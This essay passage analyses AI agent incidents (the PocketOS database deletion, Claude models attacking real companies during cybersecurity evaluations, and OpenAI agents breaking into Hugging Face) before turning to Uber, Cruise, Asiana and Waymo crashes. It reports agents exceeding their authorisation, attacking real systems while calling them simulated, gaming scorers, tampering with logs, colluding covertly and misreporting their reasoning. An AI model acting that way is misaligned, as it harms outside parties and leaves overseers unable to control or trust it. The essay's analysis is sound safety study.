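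Parts of the reply could be checked against a log, such as the statement that nobody had asked for a deletion. It would be harder to confirm that the agent "guessed". It may have assumed that the volume belonged only to staging, or it may never have considered which environment the volume belonged to. Either could have led to the same reply, because a model can misdescribe how it reached a result, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it described the school method of addition after using a different one.

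The reply may overstate the offence. The rule quoted in it forbids destructive git commands, which alter the stored history of a program's code, but the agent had sent a deletion request to a hosting company. It is sensible to read the rule as covering both, given its purpose. But if the agent's other rules were no clearer, it may have done something its instructions didn't mention, rather than broken a rule it was already applying.

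Later tests on another model show how much such answers can depend on the question. In September 2026 Anthropic replayed recordings of Claude Opus 4.7 attacking a real company's website, stopped them partway and asked the model whether it had authorisation. It said yes 75 per cent of the time. When the researchers then asked who had granted the authorisation, and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that its actions were not permitted. Asking an agent to explain a disaster likewise invites an admission of fault.

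A better test would be to replay the PocketOS session many times from just before the deletion, with an added line stating that the volume served production. If the agent usually stopped, its assumption about staging probably mattered. If it usually went ahead with the deletion, the reason it gave in its confession was wrong. Crane's post doesn't describe such a test, but Anthropic has run similar ones on its own incidents.

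### Test runs that reached real companies

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations during tests. Staff reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that this happened in six. Each test was a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model must break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. The prompt told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but set no limits on where it could look.

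The machines were in fact connected to the internet. Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the exercises, had misunderstood each other, and neither knew about the connection until Anthropic searched its records in late July. So the staff believed the machines were offline when they told the models so. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached hadn't noticed the intrusions either.

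In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't get what it needed from its fictional target. It then found a real company with nearly the same name and attacked that instead. In all four, it eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the company's system was real, but it didn't stop. In two of them, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, it downloaded users' data and deleted an account.

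Anthropic's later questioning suggests that this model was mistaken more about whether it had permission than about whether the company was real. In 89 per cent of its answers, it said the company was real. When asked what the system was, it gave an average probability of 47 per cent to a real company working with the organisers and 25 per cent to a real company with no connection to the exercise. In replays, proof that the business was several years old barely changed how often the model acted against the site (67 per cent, compared with 69 without it). A notice on the site forbidding access cut this to 23 per cent, and a firm note from the operator cut it to zero.

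Claude Mythos 5 did question whether its environment was simulated. It planned to publish a harmful software package that the fictional company's computers would install, and wrote that on the real internet this would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then convinced itself that the environment wasn't real, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026, which presumably seemed false because its training text came from earlier years. It published the package, and fifteen outside systems ran it. These were probably all security firms' automated scanners, but the model took them for scripted actors in the exercise. It used credentials from one of them to enter the firm's database.

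The third model, which Anthropic uses only for internal research, lost its target machine when the exercise shut that machine down after 24 hours. While looking for it, the model tested whether the internet was real and decided that it was a sealed copy. The model broke into a company's system, later recognised that the company was real, and stopped.

In July Anthropic took some encouragement from this, since the newest of the three models had behaved best. Its September replays make the stop look more like luck. Starting from the moment when the model had recognised the company, only 5.5 per cent of replays led it to back off within ten actions. If each further stretch of ten actions had the same independent chance, the probability of stopping within 100 actions would be

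1 − 0.945¹⁰ = 0.43

If the choices depended on one another, the model might have gone on indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth. The original exercise had no command for abandoning a broken exercise without penalty. When Anthropic gave the model one, it always used it within four turns of losing its target.

In September Anthropic also disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which it found while assembling records for an outside review. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally cut off its own target. It tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the test software stopped it. It tried seven more times and also broke into an outside organisation's system. In its reasoning, the model never called the outside machines simulated, but it usually treated them as part of the exercise.

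| Model | What its reasoning took the outside systems to be | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, early version | Part of the exercise | Tried to quit eight times, but broke in |
| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Real, and sometimes part of the exercise | Continued every time |
| Mythos 5 | Possibly real, then simulated | Continued until time ran out |
| Internal research model | A copy of the internet, then real | Stopped |

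### Was it mainly an operational failure?

In its July post, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". There is a good case for this. If the machines had been offline, as everyone intended, no outsider would have been harmed. The prompt also contained a false statement and gave the models a reason to expect realistic fakes. A person given those instructions might also have mistaken the first real website for a fake.

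The test of this view is whether a model stops when it has good reason to doubt the false statement. Anthropic replayed Mythos 5's run from the point where the model was about to commit to its plan, adding signs that the internet was real. The model said that the target might be real in about 88 per cent of replays with these signs, compared with about 11 per cent without them, but it went ahead about 45 per cent of the time either way. Telling the model outright that the host was on the public internet did stop it from using the original route, though in 22 per cent of those replays it looked for a simulated one instead. So the model's picture of its situation influenced its actions somewhat, but only when the evidence ruled out any other interpretation.

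The model had also interpreted the evidence selectively. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the computer outputs from the run, one at a time, and the copies judged 79 per cent of them to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly said so about only 1 per cent. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the fresh copies had to say whether each output came from a real system and the original could ignore the question. But the original described 72 per cent of the outputs as part of the simulation, so it often did answer the question and was usually wrong.

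Anthropic suspects that the model's recent actions made it more likely to continue in the same direction. When researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, Mythos 5 stopped immediately in 90 per cent of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in 40 per cent if it had taken three turns since. In July Anthropic had thought that a clear statement of scope in the prompt would probably have prevented the incidents. It might have, since the models would have read it before committing to a plan. But these runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so the statement would have had to keep influencing the models for a long time.

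A separate incident involved no such false statement. The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in a similar exercise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model still took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In one run, it tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented identities to pressure its maintainer. In its reasoning, the model claimed that the maintainers were part of the simulation.

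Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that the model attacked in 83 per cent of replays, but in only 13 per cent when a warning about real people was placed in its notes before the attack began. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped in only 5 per cent of replays when given explicit evidence that the developers were real. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, adds that three other models began the attack in between 0 and 13 per cent of replays from the same point, which suggests that the set-up alone did not cause the behaviour.

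Training may be part of the cause. Anthropic made two versions of Mythos 5 and trained only one of them on tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason, where the model was rewarded only for accepting failure. Employees found the other version more usable, and Anthropic released it. Anthropic now says that leaving out those tasks was a mistake that probably made the model worse, although it found no single root cause. It also notes that models train largely in simulated settings, which may bias them towards treating a setting as simulated whenever they are unsure.

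The misconfiguration therefore explains how the models in Anthropic's incidents reached real systems, but not why they continued once they had. Anthropic now largely accepts this, and says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said. An automated monitor made the same mistake when Anthropic tested it on the Mythos 5 run. It flagged about 1 per cent of the model's actions when given the model's reasoning, and about 50 per cent when given only the actions.

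It is unclear whether Mythos 5 believed that it was in a simulation. Tools that translate its internal states into words found signs of "this is real" at 44 of the 234 actions where its reasoning referred to a simulation. The tools can produce false output, and Anthropic calls this evidence weak. The model also gave contradictory answers. When it admitted some chance of real harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it usually withdrew the admission. If belief requires a stable disposition, these contradictions are some reason to think that the model had no settled belief about whether it was in a simulation.

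Nearly all the evidence about the four incidents comes from Anthropic, whose models caused them, though it has published the Mythos 5 transcript for others to study. METR agreed to review the incidents independently for an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts and staff. On 5 November, METR published a report on Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes that report as separate from the inquiry into the hacking incidents, whose findings don't seem to have appeared by then.

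### The attack on Hugging Face

Anthropic had searched its records because of an incident at OpenAI. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated test environment and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining the agents' behaviour for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Wijk and Cotra took part for METR and Greenblatt came from Redwood Research, both AI safety groups.

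The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit weaknesses in software. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the findings, says that within four hours they found a cheat that worked across the whole test. They then spent days trying to get the scoring software to accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately shared an unauthorised message board. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 700 of them took part in the attack.

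The Decoder reported that OpenAI first said the agents broke in to steal the test's solutions. In noze's summary of METR's reconstruction, the agents were trying to find out how the scorer worked. METR's explanation fits the order of events better, because the agents already had a cheat for every task and so had less use for the solutions than for a way to make the scorer accept what they submitted.

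Claude's runs began with a false statement about where the exercise ended, and the models reached the internet by an open path. OpenAI's agents had to exploit an unknown software flaw to get out. Their behaviour can be explained without assuming they were mistaken about whether Hugging Face was real. OpenAI's staff wanted to measure skill at exploiting software, but the agents acted as if the task were to get a program to record a success. This was specification gaming on a much larger scale than o3's. Telling the agents that Hugging Face was a real company might have changed little.

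Anthropic ran its own models through a simplified simulation of the attack. None of the eight ordinary models attacked the imitation Hugging Face, but a version of Claude that researchers had deliberately trained to exploit scoring did so in 38 per cent of runs. This supports METR's account of the motive only indirectly, because OpenAI's models were trained differently. Anthropic also suspects that exploiting scores in training is the main reason some Claude models try to leave their test environments, so the two companies' incidents may have more in common than their first reports suggested.

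Unlike Crane, the investigators could read what the agents wrote to each other at the time. But noze reports that 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined were spoofed, so even a contemporary record may need checking against what the computers did. OpenAI also chose the dates the inquiry covered and redacted the report. The investigators say that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions.

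### What the reports can't show

It is tempting to turn Anthropic's July figures into a rate:

6 / 141,006 = 0.004 per cent

That is about one run in 23,500. But most of those runs probably never gave the model both an open connection and a target it couldn't reach. In the UK institute's exercise, which had internet access switched on, the rate was 9 in 43 (21 per cent), about 5,000 times as high. Neither figure predicts what an agent will do in a car rental company's database.

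For everyday use, nobody has even a rough total to divide by. The number of reported cases depends on several unknowns:

reported cases = sessions × rate of harm × share that someone notices and reports

If a million sessions produced ten reports, the true rate could be one in 100,000 with every case reported, or one in 1,000 with only one case in a hundred reported. The second possibility is plausible. Anthropic's first search missed one of its four incidents. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, a post on Railway's support forum, johanstivenrengifo complains that he asked an agent to analyse a connection error and it deleted his database. Nobody has verified the complaint or replied to it on the forum. Crane's case became famous because many people read his long, angry post about it.

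Incident databases collect such cases, but they can preserve an initial explanation after its author has abandoned it. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) includes a machine-written summary that attributes the breaches to misconfigured test environments. The entry dates from 1 September, about a week before Anthropic revised its diagnosis. Anyone counting causes from such entries would find many faulty set-ups and few models that had explained away the evidence.

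Experiments can supply rates, but these may be unreliable if a model suspects that it is being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic tested models in more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which they could solve only by escaping a weakened test environment. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the environment in 39 per cent of the scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1 per cent. However, Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion of a test more often than other recent Claude models did. Such suspicion may make a model behave better than it would elsewhere, or worse, as Mythos 5 did when it decided that nothing around it was real, so the 3.1 per cent figure could be too low or too high.

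METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to investigate the underlying causes of the worst ones, preferably with independent researchers. In the PocketOS case, for example, without the original instruction and the agent's reasoning before the deletion, nobody can say whether the agent misjudged which environment it was in or never considered the question.

Better logs of the agents still wouldn't show what the people involved believed. Anthropic attributes the open connection to a "misunderstanding" with Irregular, but doesn't explain what each side thought the other had arranged. Crane's account of what he believed about the token dates from after the disaster, when he had already contacted lawyers. Researchers can rerun a model's decision repeatedly with one line changed, but they can't rerun the conversation between the two companies or Crane's creation of the token.

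## Crashes where people and automation read the situation differently

After a serious crash, investigators can often recover the kind of evidence that Crane's account of the PocketOS deletion lacked. Cars with driving software record what their sensors detected and what the software did next, and some also film the person at the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) uses these records to work out why crashes happen. It is independent of the companies involved and doesn't assign blame.

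### The pedestrian in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a lit road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any marked crossing. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs how the software classified the woman as the car approached at about 44 mph.

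| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Staying still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Staying still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown object, alternating | Staying still, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Staying still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Staying still, partly in the car's path |
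| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors detected her throughout, so the problem was what the software did with the detections. To tell which way something is moving, it needs at least two sightings:

speed across the road = change in position / time between sightings

Each time the label changed, the software did not use its earlier sightings of her. It then had no speed for her and usually predicted that she would stay still. When a label lasted a little longer, the software predicted her path using a typical goal for that type of object. For a vehicle or bicycle in a lane, the goal was to follow the lane, so the software predicted that she would travel along the road when she was walking across it.

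The NTSB says that the design made no allowance for jaywalkers. According to its detailed description, however, the software could predict that someone would cross the road outside a crosswalk, but only from their observed movement and only if it had continuously labelled them a pedestrian, a label it never gave this woman.

The car could have stopped if the software had predicted her path correctly at almost any point in the first three seconds after detecting her. The software could brake at up to 7 m/s² and increase its braking by up to 5 m/s² each second. Within those limits, a car travelling at 44.7 mph needs about 42 metres to stop, a distance it would cover in 2.1 seconds without braking.

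By 1.2 seconds before impact, the prediction was right, but the software still didn't brake. Uber was worried about false alarms, so it had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency braking to let the software check the hazard or the employee take over. Nothing alerted the employee when the delay began. When it ended, the car could no longer avoid a collision within its braking limits, and in that case the software was designed only to sound an alarm and slow the car gradually. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

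Uber had also set the Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever the experimental software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movement, assuming perfect sensors. The braking system avoided hitting her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three.

The NTSB gave the employee's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing one. She had looked down, towards where she kept her phone, for about a third of the time the car was moving. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and up one second before it. She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving, and many uneventful trips can lead to misplaced trust, a familiar danger. But she wasn't watching the woman's movements, so she didn't misread them.

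Uber then changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, and to brake hard even when braking can only make a crash less severe. Fortune (2019) reports Uber's claim that the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. Uber already knew the details of that crash, so the claim is weak evidence of how the software would handle an unfamiliar one.

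### The wrong kind of collision

On 2 October 2023, a woman crossing a San Francisco street against the light stopped in front of a Nissan. Its driver hit her and fled, and the impact threw her into the path of an empty driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again and dragged her some 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

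The car moved because its software had classified the collision as a side impact, as Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) explains. The car was designed to pull over after a side impact instead of staying where it was. Exponent, an engineering firm hired to investigate, found that the software also had the wrong locations for the woman and the car itself, according to Carrier Management (2024).

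In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, pieces together a timeline from Exponent's findings and a law firm's report. Just before the impact, the car's body partly hid the woman from its laser sensors. After it, her feet and lower legs stayed in view of a side camera. The software briefly detected her legs but didn't classify or track them.

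The car stopped dragging her because of another mistake. One wheel was spinning on her leg at a different speed from the others, and the software treated this as a failed wheel-speed sensor, which triggered a stop, according to a passage of the law firm's report quoted by The Autopian. Otherwise the car might have gone up to 100 feet farther to find a place to pull over. As with some of the ConceptARC puzzles, a wrong rule produced the right output, and the stop probably spared her worse injuries.

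There is more disagreement about whether the car should have avoided hitting her in the first place. Cruise emphasised that the Nissan's driver had caused the crash. Koopman replies that the software had predicted crossing paths for the Nissan and the woman without accounting for a possible collision between them. The car also could have avoided her if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact. Exponent compared the car with a human driver, who could not have reacted that fast. Koopman objects that the company's standard keeps changing, since the industry advertises reactions faster than a human's. His criticism of the second movement doesn't depend on holding the car to a higher standard than a human, because Exponent itself concluded that an attentive driver would have known there had been an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

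Some of Cruise's staff also misunderstood the crash. Remote workers in Arizona could see and hear it within seconds, but the company first logged it as minor. Shortly after midnight, communications staff drafted a statement that the car had stopped immediately after the impact. They didn't know about the dragging, according to the law firm's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. An engineer told colleagues about it at 3.45 a.m. Cruise's leaders knew by the time they briefed officials later that day, but in most of those meetings they relied on a video to show it and didn't mention it aloud.

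The law firm found no proof that the leaders meant to deceive anyone, but Cruise and General Motors were its clients, and it didn't interview the regulators. Whatever they intended, the drafted statement shows that a company can have the right data about a crash and still give a wrong account of it.

### Mode confusion and Asiana 214

Aviation researchers have long studied how people misread machines, the opposite of what happened in Tempe and San Francisco, where the software misread a person. An autopilot has several modes, and the same control movement can have different effects in each. Mode confusion occurs when a pilot thinks the system is in one mode when it is in another. An automation surprise occurs when the system does something the pilot didn't expect. A surprised pilot knows that something is wrong, but a pilot who is mistaken about the mode may not find out until much later.

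On 6 July 2013, Asiana flight 214, a Boeing 777, hit a seawall just before the runway at San Francisco. Three passengers died and 49 people were seriously injured, according to the NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014).

SKYbrary's *B772, San Francisco CA USA, 2013* describes a plane that was too high as it came in to land. The pilot flying it chose an autopilot mode called "flight level change" to bring it down faster. But that mode flies the plane to the altitude the crew has set, and they had set a higher one in case they had to abandon the landing and try again. When the pilot noticed the plane beginning to climb, he switched off the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle.

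Moving the levers put the autothrottle, which adjusts engine power automatically, into a mode called HOLD, in which it no longer controls the plane's speed. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change, so the way they had dealt with the surprise led to the confusion.

Cox, an NTSB investigator who worked on the crash, explains that pilots of older planes had to disconnect the autothrottle to change the power temporarily. In newer planes, HOLD lets them take over by moving the levers. This is useful when a pilot wants to control the power himself, but the pilot in this crash didn't know that he had to control it.

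The crew nearly restored automatic speed control by accident. Each pilot had a flight director, a display that shows how to steer. With the autopilot off, switching off both displays would have made the autothrottle control speed again. Slides by NTSB staff show that the crew followed an informal practice of turning the displays off and putting one back on, but never had both off at the same time. The plane passed through the correct descent path at about 500 feet with its engines still idling. The second pilot called out the speed and added power at 90 feet, which was too late.

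The NTSB found that the probable cause was the crew's mismanaging the descent, unintentionally switching off the automatic speed control, failing to monitor their speed and taking too long to abandon the landing. It also found that Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training had described the system inadequately, which made a mistake about modes more likely. GBH (2014) reports the argument that the pilots reasonably believed the autothrottle would keep the plane fast enough. Asiana thought the system should have been designed to do so even in HOLD.

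Both sides have a point. A pilot who watched the airspeed would have seen it falling, even without knowing anything about modes. But pilots have less reason to watch a speed they think a machine is holding, and the manuals did little to correct that belief. Better monitoring would have caught this mistake and many others that a change to HOLD would not have addressed.

### Robotaxis and school buses

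American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove past them. In one case in Austin, Texas, a student was crossing, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

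Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains why some of its cars drove on when they should have stopped for school buses. The software includes features that keep the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A new version, in wide use from mid-September, changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. Sometimes the software correctly determined that the car should stop for a school bus, but misjudged the bus driver's intention and predicted that the car was in the way, so the car drove on to clear a path.

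Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November to prioritize waiting for the bus over getting out of its way. The company reported no collisions. However, CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported at least four more violations by late January.

The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a Waymo car in Austin that stopped for a school bus on 12 January 2026 and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the same bus. Asking a person would have helped many of the software agents tested on vague instructions, but it helps only if the person answers correctly.

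In November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, opened a query into whether the fix had been adequate. Most of the Waymo school bus incidents it counted came after 17 November 2025. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that the total is not public and that the query is not a finding that the fix was inadequate. Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

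The fix didn't end the problem, but it may have reduced it. The faulty version was in wide use for only about two months, and the period after the fix was probably longer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there were 10 incidents in the two months before the fix and 20 in the eight months after. Two-thirds would then have come after the fix, although the monthly rate had halved. To judge the fix, NHTSA needs to know how often the cars met stopped buses in each period.

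The August software may not explain every case either. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools counted nine violations from May 2025 onwards. Any violations that happened before that software was on the road had another cause.

Other problems in 2025 and 2026 also involved situations more than single objects. Lung and Carlson (2026) report in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* that Waymo's cars stopped and blocked traffic during a power failure in San Francisco in December 2025 because the traffic lights were out. According to a 2026 recall notice from NHTSA, the cars might slow down for standing water on a fast road and then drive into it. According to another NHTSA notice, they might enter a closed construction zone on a freeway and continue at speed. Waymo tightened its weather limits and restricted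 freeway driving while it worked on permanent fixes. This was sensible because a car can avoid a situation its software handles badly before anyone knows how to fix the software.

### Crash rates

Like the reports about software agents, these investigations can't show how often failures happen. To compare driverless cars with human drivers, researchers need crash rates per mile for both on similar roads.

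techyes' *Waymo school buses probe* quotes Waymo's claim to have twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. The claim comes from the company, and it depends on which drivers and roads Waymo chose for the comparison. It also leaves out near misses. None of the school-bus violations that Waymo described in its recall would count, because no one was hit.

Comparing death rates also requires a lot of driving. According to NHTSA, Waymo's software passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and was adding about two million a week. On American roads as a whole, a little more than one person dies per 100 million miles. A fleet as safe as the average would therefore have had about one death by then, so researchers could learn little about its death rate from its record, but more about its injury rate, because injuries are much more common.

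Smaller fleets give even weaker evidence. Cruise said the woman in San Francisco was the first pedestrian one of its cars had injured in over five million miles. One injury in that distance is consistent with a true rate between one per 0.9 million miles and one per 200 million (a 95 per cent interval).

Waymo also claims to be safer than people around school buses, and has pointed out that human drivers in Austin committed more than 10,000 violations a year before the school district reduced them. Waymo's cars committed about 24 in roughly half a school year, or perhaps 48 over a full one, which is about 0.5 per cent of the human total. They therefore did better than people only if they made up more than about one in 200 of the vehicles that met stopped buses. This is far from obvious, because driverless cars are such a small share of Austin's traffic.

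How well a car seems to have handled a crash also depends on what it is compared with. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a girl who ran into the road near her school in Santa Monica, California, leaving her with minor injuries. Waymo said that the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 before it hit her, and that, according to its peer-reviewed model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14. The comparison covers how quickly each would brake in that situation, but a careful driver might have been going slower than 17 mph past a school when children were arriving. NHTSA is examining how the cars behave in such places.

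### Is "misunderstanding" the right word?

A sceptic could say that "misclassification" and "poor design" are enough to describe these cases. I think this is right about the repair, because an engineer can correct software that discards its tracking history without asking whether it understood anything. Saying that the software "misunderstood" adds nothing to an exact description of which data it discarded.

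"Misclassification" is too narrow a term for several of the cases. Waymo's cars recognised the school buses but wrongly predicted what they would do. In Tempe, the software mislabelled the woman, but a driver who mistook her for a cyclist would still have seen something crossing the road and braked. The wrong labels did so much harm because the software relied on them to predict her movement.

"Poor design" is too broad a term because it covers two faults in the Tempe crash that need different remedies. One was the labels, and the other was the one-second delay, when the prediction was right but the design kept the software from acting on it. Better prediction would have made the delay matter less in this crash, but a car with perfect predictions and the same delay could still hit someone who steps out suddenly.

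Under the working definition of understanding, the important faults are the connections the software missed. Uber's software failed to connect the woman's position at one moment with her position at the next, and Cruise's failed to connect a pedestrian the car had just hit with the wheel that was slipping. Describing the faults this way helps testers decide what to vary. For example, they could change a moving object's label and check whether the software still predicts its path correctly. That test doesn't require an adversarial example. As with the doctor's model, the sceptic can describe the test without the word "understanding", but she can't design it from label accuracy alone.

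The word "understand" is more useful for explaining a crash when the person, rather than the machine, is wrong. The NTSB faulted both the Uber employee and the Asiana pilots for poor monitoring, but only the pilots seem to have relied on a false belief about what the machine was doing. They would very likely have added power sooner if they had known that the autothrottle was no longer holding their speed. Telling the Uber employee how the software predicted paths would probably not have saved the pedestrian, because the employee wasn't looking at the road.

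The NTSB has not yet explained why the worker in Michigan answered "No". Training might prevent another wrong answer if the flashing lights were clear on the screen, but if the picture was poor or out of date, the worker may have understood it correctly, and Waymo would need to improve the video.
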